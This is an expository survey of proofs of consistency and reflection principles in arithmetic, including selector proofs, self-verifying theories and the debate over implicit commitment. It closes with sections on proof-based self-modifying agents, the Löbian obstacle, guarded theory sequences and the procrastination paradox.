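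So we can't tell whether a theory is consistent from the existence of a selector proof. The informal argument behind the proof can still persuade, but it assumes that the axioms are true, which already implies that they are consistent. Artemov himself writes that the value of such a proof depends on how much one trusts the theory. The 2026 paper adds that the proof is a finite certificate, which one can check instead of trusting infinitely many derivations. But checking the certificate establishes only that PA proves the verifier's conclusion. One still has to trust PA to believe that conclusion, and then to believe the proof that s produces for a given d. The same problem applies to the paper's suggestion that automated provers and AI systems could verify themselves in this way.

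According to Gadsby, EA is strong enough to verify the selector. Someone who accepts only EA can therefore be sure that, for every d, PA proves that d is not a proof of 0 = 1. But the proofs the selector produces use more and more of PA's induction axioms, which such a person doubts.

Grobner draws a more modest conclusion, that selector proofs refine Gödel's theorem and do not challenge it. He distinguishes three things one might have for a theory T:

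- a function that gives a proof in T of each sentence on the list, as the cheap selector does
- a function that finds the finitely many axioms used in d, proves in T that they are consistent, and infers that d is not a proof of 0 = 1
- a proof in T of the single sentence Con(T)

Gödel's theorem rules out only the proof of Con(T). Grobner counts only the second kind of function as a selector proof of consistency. His definition excludes the trivial selector by specifying how the proofs must be built. He shows that the set theory ZF also has a selector proof in this sense. This reading fits the mathematics best. Artemov's proof shows that, for a single derivation, the usual argument from truth needs only a partial truth predicate, which PA can express.

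### How far selector proofs reach

A selector proof is *compact* if there is a finite part W of PA such that PA proves that all the selected proofs are proofs in W. Gadsby shows that a compact selector proof for the instances of a formula F(x) yields an ordinary proof of ∀x F(x), because PA proves uniform reflection for W. Conversely, an ordinary proof of ∀x F(x) uses finitely many axioms, and the same axioms prove every instance. Artemov uses this result to answer Beklemishev's question about which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem rules out. His answer is that the theorem rules out the compact ones.

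Some well-known statements that PA cannot prove have non-compact selector proofs in PA. They include the Paris–Harrington principle and the claims that every Goodstein sequence ends and that every list in the Worm process becomes empty.

Gadsby measured how much more selector proofs can prove than ordinary proofs by using the infinite rule that infers ∀x φ(x) from all its instances. Ordinary proofs in PA correspond to proof trees that use this rule and have height below ε0, while selector proofs correspond to trees of height at most ε0. In both cases, PA must be able to verify that the tree is correct. The height can reach ε0 for selector proofs because each instance has a tree of height below ε0, and one last use of the rule joins these trees. The matching bound for computable functions is that PA has a selector proof that F_ε0(x) has a value for every x, but none that F_ε0(F_ε0(x)) does.

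Gadsby shows that we gain nothing by repeating the idea with a second function that selects proofs that the first function's outputs are proofs. Any list with such a two-layer proof also has a one-layer proof, because PA can prove that every instance of explicit reflection is provable.

Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found a limit in 2019: PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). This follows quickly from Gadsby's equivalence. If there were such a selector proof, PA would prove

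Con(PA) → Con(PA + Con(PA))

and PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. In general, PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when it proves that W is consistent if PA is. Gadsby credits this result to Aleksandar Ignjatović. Hilbert had wanted to justify strong theories by elementary means, and *Provability of Consistency* concedes that a proof in PA of the consistency of ZF remains out of reach.

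Some theories lie strictly between PA and PA + Con(PA). *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (Henk and Pakhomov, 2016) studies three variants of slow provability, and adding the consistency statement for any one of them to PA gives such a theory.

Freund had shown that PA + Con(PA) proves the consistency of PA with slow reflection. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) obtains results of this kind with a selector, a function that gives, for each x, a proof in PA that x is not a proof of 0 = 1 from PA with slow reflection for Σ1 sentences. If PA is consistent, these Π1 theorems are true, so the stronger theory is consistent too. PA therefore has a selector proof of the consistency of PA with α rounds of slow consistency, for each α below ε0. After ε0 rounds the theory proves Con(PA), and the Kurahashi–Sinclaire limit applies.

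### Weak theories that prove their own consistency

A different approach keeps the single sentence Con(T) and weakens the theory. Dan Willard's theories include their own consistency as an axiom. For any theory A whose axioms a machine can list, the diagonal construction gives a sentence stating that 0 = 1 cannot be proved from A together with that same sentence. If A contains PA, adding this sentence produces an inconsistent theory, because the new theory proves its own consistency. Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, found weaker theories that remain consistent when the sentence is added.

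These theories avoid functions whose values can be larger than their inputs. Instead of addition and multiplication, they use subtraction, division and a few others, such as logarithms and roots. They can still prove all of PA's Π1 theorems once those theorems are rewritten in this vocabulary. For example, x + y = y + x becomes "if x ≤ z and z − x = y, then z − y = x". But these theories do not prove that any two numbers have a product. Those that prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs, which may use lemmas, cannot prove that any two numbers have a sum either. Theories that keep addition can prove only that there is no proof of 0 = 1 in a system that forbids lemmas.

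The weakness helps because the proof of the second incompleteness theorem repeatedly passes from one proof to a longer proof about it, which has a larger code. A theory that cannot prove that larger numbers exist cannot formalize this argument.

There is little room for improvement. Pavel Pudlák showed that no consistent theory containing Q proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs. Robert Solovay showed that the same holds for a theory that proves PA's Π1 theorems about subtraction and division and otherwise assumes only that every number has a successor.

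Willard's theories also prove a restricted form of reflection. If a sentence has a proof, then it holds when its "for every" quantifiers range only over numbers up to x, for any x that is not too close to a possible largest number. The theories do not rule out a largest number because they lack the axiom that every number has a successor. For a Σ1 sentence, which has no unbounded "for every", this amounts to full reflection, □φ → φ. Willard proves that even theories this weak cannot prove full reflection for all Π1 sentences. In stronger theories consistency implies Π1 reflection, but the proof of that implication also depends on constructing longer proofs.

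Willard wanted to explain how people can bring themselves to reason at all if no reasonable system can assume its own consistency. His theories show that a consistent system can assume this. They give no evidence that they are consistent, because they take their consistency as an axiom, and Willard's proof that adding the axiom keeps them consistent comes from outside the theories. Researchers have also found examples in set theory. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) uses a fixed translation of arithmetic into the language of sets and shows that the theory proves the translated sentence stating its own consistency.

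### A new word for "provable"

The philosopher Bruno Whittle keeps the arithmetic and changes how the theory talks about proofs. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, starts from any theory T that one accepts and adds a new predicate Pr, intended to mean "provable in the extended theory". It applies directly to sentences, not to their codes, and obeys two rules:

- From φ, infer Pr(φ).
- From ¬φ, infer ¬Pr(φ).

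The extended theory refutes 0 = 1, so the second rule gives ¬Pr(0=1). To prove more generally that no sentence and its negation are both provable, Whittle adds the axiom that whatever follows logically from provable sentences is provable. If some sentence and its negation were both provable, 0 = 1 would then be provable too, contradicting ¬Pr(0=1).

Whittle proves that if T is true under its intended interpretation, then the extended theory is also true when Pr is interpreted as provability in the extended theory. Pr satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3, so the second incompleteness theorem does not apply to it. Whittle considers D3 desirable but not essential, and compares this to theories of truth, where philosophers accept languages that contain their own truth predicates even though those predicates lack some desirable properties.

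An obvious objection is that the rules would be just as correct if Pr meant "true". Whittle replies that Pr is a provability predicate because that is what he introduced it to mean, and that axioms rarely determine the meaning of their terms. The reply may settle what Pr means, but it does not connect Pr with proof checking. Suppose the extended theory, call it S, contains EA and has axioms and rules that a machine can check. It then also has a standard provability predicate, Prov_S. If S is consistent, it cannot prove

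Prov_S(⌜0=1⌝) → Pr(0=1)

because together with ¬Pr(0=1) this would give Con(S). So S proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in the new sense, but it cannot rule out that a search through its own proofs will find one.

Whittle also describes a theory that satisfies all three derivability conditions for Pr and still proves its own consistency. The theory can contain any amount of arithmetic, but its means of describing its own sentences are too limited to construct a sentence that denies its own provability. For the same reason, Pr cannot be applied to Gödel numbers in place of sentences.

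## Deciding whether to accept reflection for a theory one accepts

Most mathematicians who accept PA would also readily accept Con(PA). Yet PA does not prove Con(PA), and it proves a reflection axiom □φ → φ only when it proves φ. Is someone who accepts PA obliged to accept Con(PA) and the reflection axioms too? *Reflecting and unfolding* (Cantini 2021) traces the question to Georg Kreisel's work in the 1950s.

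### The implicit commitment thesis

Kreisel described a reflection principle as the assertion that a system is sound, and Feferman argued that anyone who accepts the system is already committed to this assertion. In 1962 Feferman wrote that axioms added by reflection differ from arbitrary ones because they "express a certain trust" in the earlier axioms. In 1988 he described reflection as finding out what is implicit in accepting a system, that is, "what one ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds". Walter Dean later named this view the *implicit commitment thesis*, according to which anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory is thereby committed to further statements in its language that the axioms do not prove.

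The thesis needs a defence, even though it would be odd to accept some axioms and reject one of their consequences. Someone who accepts φ after seeing a proof of it needs only explicit reflection, which PA proves. The axiom □φ → φ goes further because it covers all proofs at once, including those nobody has seen.

The answer depends largely on what "accept" means. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, takes accepting PA to involve relying on it and fully believing its axioms, which includes being disposed to believe any induction axiom one is shown. One can also accept a theory more weakly, merely as an instrument. Castaldo and Głowacki (2024), in *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, argue that even this carries some commitments, though weaker ones.

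*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) adds that nobody can survey an infinite set of sentences, so people accept a theory under a description, usually a short list of axioms and schemas. The provability predicate in the reflection axioms has to follow that description. This excludes Feferman's listing of the axioms, because a person must already know that PA is consistent to know that his listing matches the usual one.

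### The argument from truth

The most familiar reason for accepting Con(PA) is the short proof from the truth of the axioms, which has four steps:

1. The axioms of PA are true.
2. The rules of logic lead from truths only to truths.
3. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true.
4. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true, so PA does not prove it.

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can replace "true" here. A formal version adds a new predicate Tr for the truth of arithmetical sentences, with *compositional* axioms that reduce the truth of a sentence to the truth of simpler ones:

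- An equation between terms without variables is true if and only if the terms have the same value.
- ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true.
- φ ∧ ψ is true if and only if φ and ψ are both true.
- ∀v φ(v) is true if and only if φ(n) is true for every numeral n.

Each axiom is a single sentence that covers all arithmetical φ and ψ. Logicians call PA with these axioms CT⁻. The stronger theory CT also allows induction for formulas that contain Tr, and the argument uses this extra induction twice.

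It is needed first to show that all the induction axioms are true. By the compositional axioms, the induction axiom for φ is true if and only if

(Tr(⌜φ(0)⌝) ∧ ∀x (Tr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝) → Tr(⌜φ(Sẋ)⌝))) → ∀x Tr(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝)

This is induction for the property "putting the numeral of x into φ gives a true sentence". In CT, φ can itself be a variable ranging over codes of formulas, so one new induction axiom shows that infinitely many old ones are true. Step 3 also needs the extra induction, because the claim "every line up to line i is true" contains Tr. CT therefore proves global reflection for PA, from which RFN(PA) and Con(PA) follow.

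Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan showed in 1981 that CT⁻, which has the truth axioms without the extra induction, proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not already prove. This still holds if one adds the sentence "every axiom of PA is true". CT⁻ also proves that modus ponens preserves truth, but it cannot extend this from single steps to whole proofs. Cezary Cieśliński showed that adding only the statement that every theorem of pure logic is true is enough to prove global reflection for PA.

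Whether the argument from truth shows that accepting PA includes accepting Con(PA) therefore depends on why one accepts induction. Someone who thinks induction holds for every meaningful property will naturally extend it to truth, while someone who accepts it only for arithmetical formulas lacks that reason to do so.

Brauer raises the further difficulty of explaining why anyone who accepts PA should accept CT. A person who accepts CT is explicitly committed to reflection for PA, because it is an ordinary theorem of CT. Halbach suspects that people adopt a theory of truth, put together an informal soundness proof, and forget the additional assumptions. He concludes that "implicit commitment is a delusion".

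One could try to derive the compositional axioms from the weaker equivalences Tr(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ, which deflationists regard as a complete account of truth. *Reflecting on believability* notes that these equivalences cannot prove the compositional axioms on their own, but can once one adds uniform reflection. A deflationist who derives the axioms this way cannot also use them to justify reflection.

Even a valid argument from accepted premises may fail to give a reason for its conclusion. The philosopher Crispin Wright's example is "I seem to see my hands, so I have hands, so there is an external world". If my experience supports the belief that I have hands only on the assumption that there is an external world, the argument cannot support that assumption. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness arguments and transmission*, asks whether the argument from truth has this defect. "Conservatives" about justification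 hold that it does, because one needs a reason to believe that PA is consistent before one can be justified in believing its axioms. "Liberals" deny this and consider the argument a good one.

### Stopping at the axioms

Dean's main objection to the thesis is that some coherent standpoints justify a theory and nothing stronger. He calls such theories *epistemically stable*. One of his examples is finitism as William Tait analysed it. Tait's finitist thinks of numbers as finite sequences and accepts the functions one can construct by repeating simple operations on them. An outsider can see that the finitist's theorems are those of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA).

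Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA contains exactly the truths one can perceive by grasping the structure of the natural numbers, and what follows from them in the same way. To see that the Gödel sentence of PA is true, one must also understand it as a statement about proofs and see that PA is consistent, and Isaacson does not count these as arithmetical insights.

Brauer replies that the finitist does not accept PRA under any description. The finitist has no general concept of a function, so they can accept each principle of PRA as it comes up but cannot endorse the whole system. The thesis therefore does not apply to them.

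Brauer concedes more about PA, allowing that a very intelligent animal might grasp the axioms and reason with them without having the concept of a proof. Such an animal would have no reason to accept reflection, so Brauer restricts the thesis to those who have the concept. The thesis still applies to human mathematicians, but in restricting it Brauer grants Isaacson's point that part of the reason for accepting reflection comes from outside arithmetic.

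Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to induction up to ε0. Dean finds it implausible that everyone who accepts PA is implicitly committed to such induction, but Brauer does not. The equivalence cannot settle their disagreement, since it could just as well make induction up to ε0 look more secure.

Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza proposed a compromise in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*. They argue that everyone who accepts PA is committed at least to CT⁻ and to the truth of PA's axioms. These commitments go beyond PA but add no arithmetical theorems, so even Isaacson could agree to them.

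In *A theory of implicit commitment*, Łełyk and Nicolai show that the compromise depends on how one lists the axioms. The usual axioms of PA have the same theorems as a second list, EA + RFN(EA). Suppose all the axioms on the second list are true. They include "if EA proves φ, then φ" for every φ, so by the compositional axioms everything EA proves is true. In particular, all theorems of pure logic are true, and global reflection for PA follows by Cieśliński's result. Holding that one's axioms are true is thus a weak commitment under the first list and a strong one under the second, although EA can verify that the two lists have the same theorems.

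### Reasons that do not mention truth

Brauer's own defence replaces truth with *mathematical certainty*, by which he means having no mathematical grounds for doubt. He gives Q as an example of a theory that is certain in this sense. If an implication and its antecedent are both certain, so is its consequent. He argues that it is also certain that if the axioms hold and φ is provable from them, then φ holds. So if the axioms are certain, □φ → φ is certain too.

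The weak point is the claim about provable consequences. Suppose a theory has finitely many axioms and proves "if the axioms hold and φ is provable from them, then φ". Since it also proves its axioms, it proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The claim is therefore as strong as reflection, so someone who doubts reflection will doubt the claim too.

Brauer also doubts that the argument extends to beliefs that are justified but less than certain. If it did, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. But Gottlob Frege was arguably justified in believing his system until 1902, when Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it.

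Horsten gives up the "ought" in Feferman's formulation and defends a weaker claim, that someone who knows PA can come to know Con(PA) without justifying it. He relies on Wright's notion of *entitlement*. To find out the time, I look at my watch, and in doing so I presuppose that it works. Wright holds that one may rely on such a presupposition without evidence if there is no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would need further presuppositions that are no more secure. Wright allows only trust in the presupposition, whereas Horsten argues that a person can earn the right to believe it by reflecting in three stages:

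1. You notice that you are disposed to believe each axiom of PA and to follow the rules of logic. By induction on proofs, you conclude that you are disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
2. You realise that if you derived a contradiction in PA, your commitment to it would collapse. You can now either accept PA more cautiously or believe that it is consistent. If you keep your full acceptance, it would be irrational not to believe this.
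3. You work out how to code proofs as numbers, and so come to believe the arithmetical sentence Con(PA).

Horsten holds that you are entitled to the belief you form at stage 2, even though you have given no argument for it. This entitlement depends on whether you are justified in believing the axioms. If a follower trusts a guru only because the guru seems holy, noticing this trust does not entitle the follower to believe that the guru is reliable.

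The choice at stage 2 explains why Horsten rejects the "ought". He knows mathematicians who are not confident that ZFC is consistent, and they may reasonably accept the theory more cautiously. A finitist may also refuse the induction at stage 1, because it is not a finitist proof. Horsten makes no claim for reflection principles stronger than consistency. Halbach says he would not accept this reasoning in a logic exam in place of a soundness proof.

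Cieśliński's approach does reach stronger principles. On his analysis, a person who accepts T believes that for every theorem of T there is a normally good enough reason to believe it. He calls a sentence with such a reason *believable* and gives axioms for this notion. Con(T) turns out to be believable as follows:

1. For every x, T proves that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. (EA can show this by the cheap proof by cases, even if T is inconsistent.)
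2. Theorems of T are believable, so for every x it is believable that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1.
3. Line 2 now has a proof, so line 2 is itself believable.
4. If it is believable that every instance of a generalisation is believable, then the generalisation is believable. So Con(T) is believable.

With the same axioms, Cieśliński obtains uniform reflection iterated any finite number of times. The conclusions are provisional, because one may infer φ from "φ is believable" only if there is no reason against φ, and φ and ¬φ may both be believable.

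Łełyk and Nicolai object to line 3. Line 2 is proved in the new theory of believability, not in T, and accepting T gives no obvious reason to trust the new theory. They show that the step is essential. If only theorems of T count as believable in this way, and T is Σ1-sound, then every arithmetical sentence that the new theory proves believable is already a theorem of T.

### Two laws of commitment

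Instead of analysing acceptance, Łełyk and Nicolai look for laws that any reasonable notion of commitment should obey. They assume that commitments are closed under logical consequence and propose two laws:

- *Invariance.* Suppose EA verifies that a certain elementary function converts every proof in T′ into a proof of the same sentence in T. Then every commitment of T′ is a commitment of T.
- *Axiomatic reflection.* If EA proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then ∀x φ(x) is a commitment of T.

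Neither law is strong by itself. Invariance holds if a theory's commitments are just its theorems, and axiomatic reflection adds nothing to PA in its usual form. Together they yield uniform reflection for every T that contains EA. Take any formula φ(x):

1. EA verifies that for all numbers y and x, T proves "if y codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)".
2. Let T′ be EA with all these sentences as additional axioms. Proofs in T′ convert into proofs in T, so by invariance T has all the commitments of T′.
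3. In T′ the sentences are axioms. By axiomatic reflection, T′ is committed to their generalisation: for all y and x, if y codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x).
4. T therefore has this commitment too, and it is equivalent to the uniform reflection axiom for φ.

The two laws require nothing more, since the theorems of T + RFN(T) obey both.

Invariance is a stronger assumption here than its wording suggests. Someone who accepts T has accepted the sentences in line 1 only as theorems, each with its own proof, whereas in T′ they form a single pattern of axioms. Another example from the same paper shows how much this difference can matter. It adds to PA, for each n, the axiom that no number below n codes a proof of a contradiction in second-order arithmetic, a far stronger theory with variables for sets of numbers. If second-order arithmetic is consistent, PA already proves each of these axioms by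 calculation. But axiomatic reflection commits anyone who accepts the longer list of axioms to the consistency of second-order arithmetic. Invariance does not transfer this commitment to PA, because EA cannot verify that PA proves all the added axioms.

A defender of Dean can therefore accept axiomatic reflection and reject invariance, on the grounds that commitments depend on the axioms one started from. Łełyk and Nicolai would answer that a person who can convert every proof from one list of axioms into a proof from the other has no reason to treat the lists differently. That seems right for deciding which theorems to believe, but it is less clear for generalisations that neither list proves.

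The laws describe idealised people who believe every logical consequence of their axioms, and they set only a lower limit on commitment. They also rely on every number having a numeral. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* gives set theory a name for every set and finds that the two laws then add nothing. The names do not occur in the axioms, so a proof that something holds of one named set already proves it for all sets. The paper replaces invariance with a principle that compares theories by translating each into the other.

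### If the accepted theory is unsound

The theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, but anyone who accepts it and adds the true sentence Con(U) gets a contradiction. Halbach uses theories like this one against versions of the thesis that apply to every consistent theory.

The defences of reflection treat U differently. The argument from truth fails at its first step because one of U's axioms is false. Adding the compositional axioms with full induction to U exposes the problem, because they prove Con(PA), which contradicts that axiom. Horsten's conditions for entitlement also fail, since a person who accepts U has, by their own standards, a proof that U is inconsistent. For Cieśliński, Con(U) and its negation are both believable, so the person should not yet believe either on this basis. The laws of Łełyk and Nicolai, however, give U inconsistent commitments, a consequence Łełyk and Nicolai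 accept for theories whose defect can be detected in EA.

Restricting the thesis to sound theories would avoid the problem but make the thesis useless as a guide, because one would have to know that PA is sound before applying the thesis to PA. Halbach therefore requires that a person who accepts the theory be able to check any condition placed on it.

### Accepting again and again

If accepting PA commits one to Con(PA), then accepting PA + Con(PA) should commit one to the consistency of that theory, and so on. This regress is less damaging than a demand to prove the consistency of every assumption before using it, because the justification for PA does not depend on the later steps.

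Still, a theory can pass the first step and fail a later one. Smith's theory V adds to PA the false axiom that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. V + Con(V) is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency, because it proves everything that PA + Con(PA) proves and also proves that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. Adding the consistency statement for V + Con(V) therefore produces a contradiction. Similar axioms about later stages postpone the failure for as many rounds as one likes.

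Brauer welcomes the regress, in which certainty in a theory extends to its reflection axioms, then to the reflection axioms of the enlarged theory, and so on. It follows that nobody can be mathematically certain that a given list of machine-recognisable axioms proves all and only the mathematically certain sentences. Anyone who was certain of this would also be certain that the list is consistent, which the list does not prove.

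Horsten's account is harder to repeat. It starts from axioms that one is justified in believing, but after the first application the axioms include Con(PA), which one believes without justification. One can repeat the argument from truth, but each repetition requires a new truth predicate for the language that contains the previous truth predicate.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* repeats the two laws and obtains α rounds of uniform reflection for each α below ω². It conjectures that the same method reaches ω^ω. To pass a limit stage such as ω, a person must endorse the whole procedure and not just each of its steps.

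Endorsing repeated reflection can be a mistake even when the starting theory looks harmless. Halbach considers PA with a truth predicate that also applies to sentences containing "true". The theory has the compositional axioms for ¬, ∧ and ∀, and induction for all formulas. It proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove, and it proves that all theorems of pure logic are true, including those containing "true". Halbach then adds global reflection repeatedly. After any finite number of rounds, every arithmetical sentence the theory proves is still true. The union of these stages is consistent but not ω-consistent, and adding global reflection to the union gives a contradiction.

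Someone who accepts a reasonable theory might thereby be implicitly committed to every sentence, which Halbach calls the overthinking objection. One can answer that the starting theory was unreasonable after all, but one could not have discovered this from its arithmetical theorems. Someone who thinks that the axioms of PA are true and that induction applies to truth has good grounds for accepting one round of reflection for PA. They would need further grounds to commit in advance to accepting every round of reflection for an arbitrary theory.

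## Using reflection in an agent that acts on proofs

A mathematician who trusts PA can decide to accept a reflection principle for it, but a program that acts only on what it can prove cannot, because its design fixes the theory in which it looks for proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) examines when such a program could justify building another program like itself or rewriting its own code. A design "tiles" if each agent can approve a successor of the same design, as identical tiles can cover a floor without end.

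### Approving a successor

Let T be a theory that contains PA and describes the agent's surroundings. The sentence G expresses the agent's goal. The agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that if it takes the action, then G. It is considering whether to build a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule.

Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that it leads to G. Write Does(b) for "the successor takes action b". On the assumption that the agent builds the successor, the natural argument goes like this:

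1. The agent knows the successor's program, so T proves that the successor takes an action b only if Prov_T(⌜Does(ḃ) → G⌝).
2. T also proves that the successor will take some action.
3. For every b, if Prov_T(⌜Does(ḃ) → G⌝), then Does(b) → G.
4. Whatever the successor does, G therefore follows.

Step 3 is the uniform reflection axiom of T for the formula Does(x) → G. The variable x is necessary because the agent does not know which action its successor will choose. If the agent could predict every choice, it would have little reason to build a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the term "Vingean principle", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for the idea that an agent should approve its successor by reasoning about the successor's design, without working out its actions in advance.

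By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 for a particular action b only if it already proves Does(b) → G. The agent would need this proof even for actions that would ruin the plan. It cannot rule those actions out by proving that the successor will never find a proof in their favour, because a consistent T never proves that any sentence is unprovable in T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

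They did not predict that the obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI, or prevent an AI from improving itself. The obstacle concerns a model of rational action. The rule lets an agent act on its own proofs indefinitely but forbids it to build an exact copy of itself, even though the copy would be just as reliable.

### Trust that runs out

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let level 0 be PA, and let each later level add uniform reflection for the one before. An agent at level 3 has the axioms for step 3 if its successor works at level 2. That successor can build one at level 1, which can build one at level 0, where the sequence ends. Each successor can also prove fewer theorems than the agent that built it. For example, level 1 proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but level 0 does not.

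Even if the first agent starts at an infinite level, there must be a last generation, because each successor has a lower level and ordinals cannot decrease forever. Level ω combines all the finite levels, so an agent there can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to choose one. If it chooses level n, only n further generations can follow. An agent at level ω + 1 can build one at level ω, which then faces the same choice.

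A designer could choose n to be 10^100, which takes only a few symbols to write, and never reach the limit in practice. But the agents would still weaken their theories for reasons unrelated to their tasks, and no agent could have a successor as strong as itself.

One might instead relax the rule for acting and let the agent take any "acceptable" action, where an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This rule permits every action, although it seems to require that someone eventually prove the action safe. For any action, let A be the sentence "this action is acceptable". The definition makes T prove □A → A, so by Löb's theorem T proves A, whether or not the action is safe.

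### An endless sequence of theories

One might try to let each theory trust the next, without any theory trusting itself, by defining a sequence S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, where Sₙ is PA plus uniform reflection for Sₙ₊₁. An agent using Sₙ could then approve a successor using Sₙ₊₁, and this could continue indefinitely.

Unfortunately, all these theories are inconsistent. Let θ be the sentence "for every n, Sₙ is inconsistent", and write □ for provability in PA. The following argument goes through in PA:

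1. Assume □θ. Then for every n, PA proves that Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, and so does Sₙ, which contains PA.
2. For every n, Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, by reflection for 0 = 1.
3. So every Sₙ is inconsistent, which is θ.

PA therefore proves □θ → θ, and by Löb's theorem it proves θ. Since PA is sound, θ is true.

Herreshoff's repair adds a condition to each reflection axiom, so the axioms of Sₙ now have the form "if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF, then reflection holds for Sₙ₊₁". An agent at any particular index can check the condition by calculation, so it still has the reflection it needs. But PA can no longer prove step 2 for every n, because it cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, or that the condition is provable for every n.

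The guard has to mention a theory much stronger than PA. If it mentioned proofs in PA, the two-case argument would show in PA that every guard is provable, step 2 would hold again, and the sequence would collapse.

If ZF is consistent, so are the guarded theories. Suppose S₀ proved a false sentence. Then one of its axioms would be false, and only the guarded axioms could be. A guarded axiom is false only if its guard is true and S₁ proves something false. The same reasoning applies to S₁, S₂ and so on, so every guard would be true, and ZF would therefore be consistent. This argument can be carried out in ZF. If S₀ were inconsistent, ZF would prove that by calculation and would therefore prove its own consistency, which would make ZF inconsistent.

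The repair has a strange side effect: every Sₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add Con(ZF) to every theory in the guarded sequence, all the guards follow, so each enlarged theory proves reflection for the next guarded theory, Sₙ₊₁. It also proves that the next enlarged theory is consistent, because otherwise Sₙ₊₁ would refute Con(ZF), and by reflection Con(ZF) would be false. Step 2 therefore applies again, and the enlarged theories are all inconsistent, so every Sₙ refutes Con(ZF).

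If ZF is consistent, the agents in this sequence therefore believe a false Σ1 sentence, so they cannot safely pursue goals of the form "at some time, this happens". They can still safely pursue goals such as "every step passes this test", because a consistent theory that contains Q proves no false Π1 sentence.

For example, suppose that someone must press a button at some time. Each agent searches, for a generous but limited time, for a proof that the button will still get pressed if it leaves the button alone and starts the next agent. If it finds one, it leaves the button alone; otherwise it presses the button. Agent n can reason that its successor will either press the button or find a proof in Sₙ₊₁ that the button will get pressed later. Agent n concludes by reflection that the button will get pressed in either case, so it leaves the button alone. Every agent reasons this way, so nobody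 presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

### An unknown number of steps

Benja Fallenstein found a repair that uses one theory for all the agents. Add to PA a constant κ, which stands for some unspecified natural number, and call the new theory T_κ. For each formula φ, it has an axiom stating that if κ is greater than 0, then whatever T_κ proves by way of φ is true once κ − 1 replaces κ:

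κ > 0 → ∀x (Prov_{T_κ}(⌜φ(ẋ, κ)⌝) → φ(x, κ − 1))

All the axioms are true of the natural numbers whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. Suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything that T_κ proves is true when κ is n. The new axioms state this when κ is n + 1, so they are true then too.

The agents need a goal that mentions κ. Suppose the agent that acts at time t requires a proof in T_κ that its action keeps things safe through time t + κ. Its successor acts at time t + 1, on a proof that things will stay safe through time t + 1 + κ. The first agent has to subtract 1 from κ when it relies on that proof, so it concludes that things will stay safe through t + 1 + (κ − 1), which is t + κ, as its own goal requires. If κ is 0, it needs safety only at time t, which it can check without trusting its successor. All later agents can use the same theory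 and rule.

Anyone who knows that T_κ is sound for every value of κ can conclude that the agents keep things safe forever. The agents themselves can prove safety only for κ steps, and they cannot prove that κ is at least 1, because the axioms also hold when κ is 0. So the designer has a better reason to trust the agents than the agents have to trust each other. The method also requires goals that can be divided into separate times, which excludes goals such as "someone presses the button at some time".

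### Weaver's four trust problems

The trouble extends beyond successors. Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In each, an agent is allowed to act if it proves a certain sentence in T, and it seems to know enough to act but is not allowed to.

- **Naturalistic trust.** The agent has an assistant that proves theorems in T. The assistant reports that it has proved φ, so the agent knows □φ. To obtain φ, the agent must fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it knows how the check will end.
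- **Reflective trust.** The agent has a short proof of □φ, and perhaps a program that would write out the proof of φ, but that proof is astronomically long.
- **Reflectively coherent trust.** The agent has proved that every instance of φ(x) is provable, and it needs ∀x φ(x).
- **Disjunctive trust.** The agent has proved φ ∨ □φ, and it needs φ.

The designer can easily solve the first two by letting the agent act on a proof of □φ whenever it may act on a proof of φ. This is reflection as a rule, which is harmless if T is Σ1-sound.

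Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could solve the third problem by designing T to prove ∀x φ(x) whenever it proves ∀x Prov_T(⌜φ(ẋ)⌝). Weaver showed that no consistent theory of the relevant kind has this property. By the two-case argument, T proves that for every x, the sentence "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" has a proof in T. If T had the property, it would then prove Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The guarded sequence and T_κ are consistent, so they lack the property.

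The fourth problem arises even for a familiar sentence. PA proves

Con(PA) ∨ □Con(PA)

because if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(PA). But if PA is sound, it proves neither half. An agent that reasons in PA and may act on Con(PA) is therefore stuck, even after the designer has added □Con(PA) as a ground for action.

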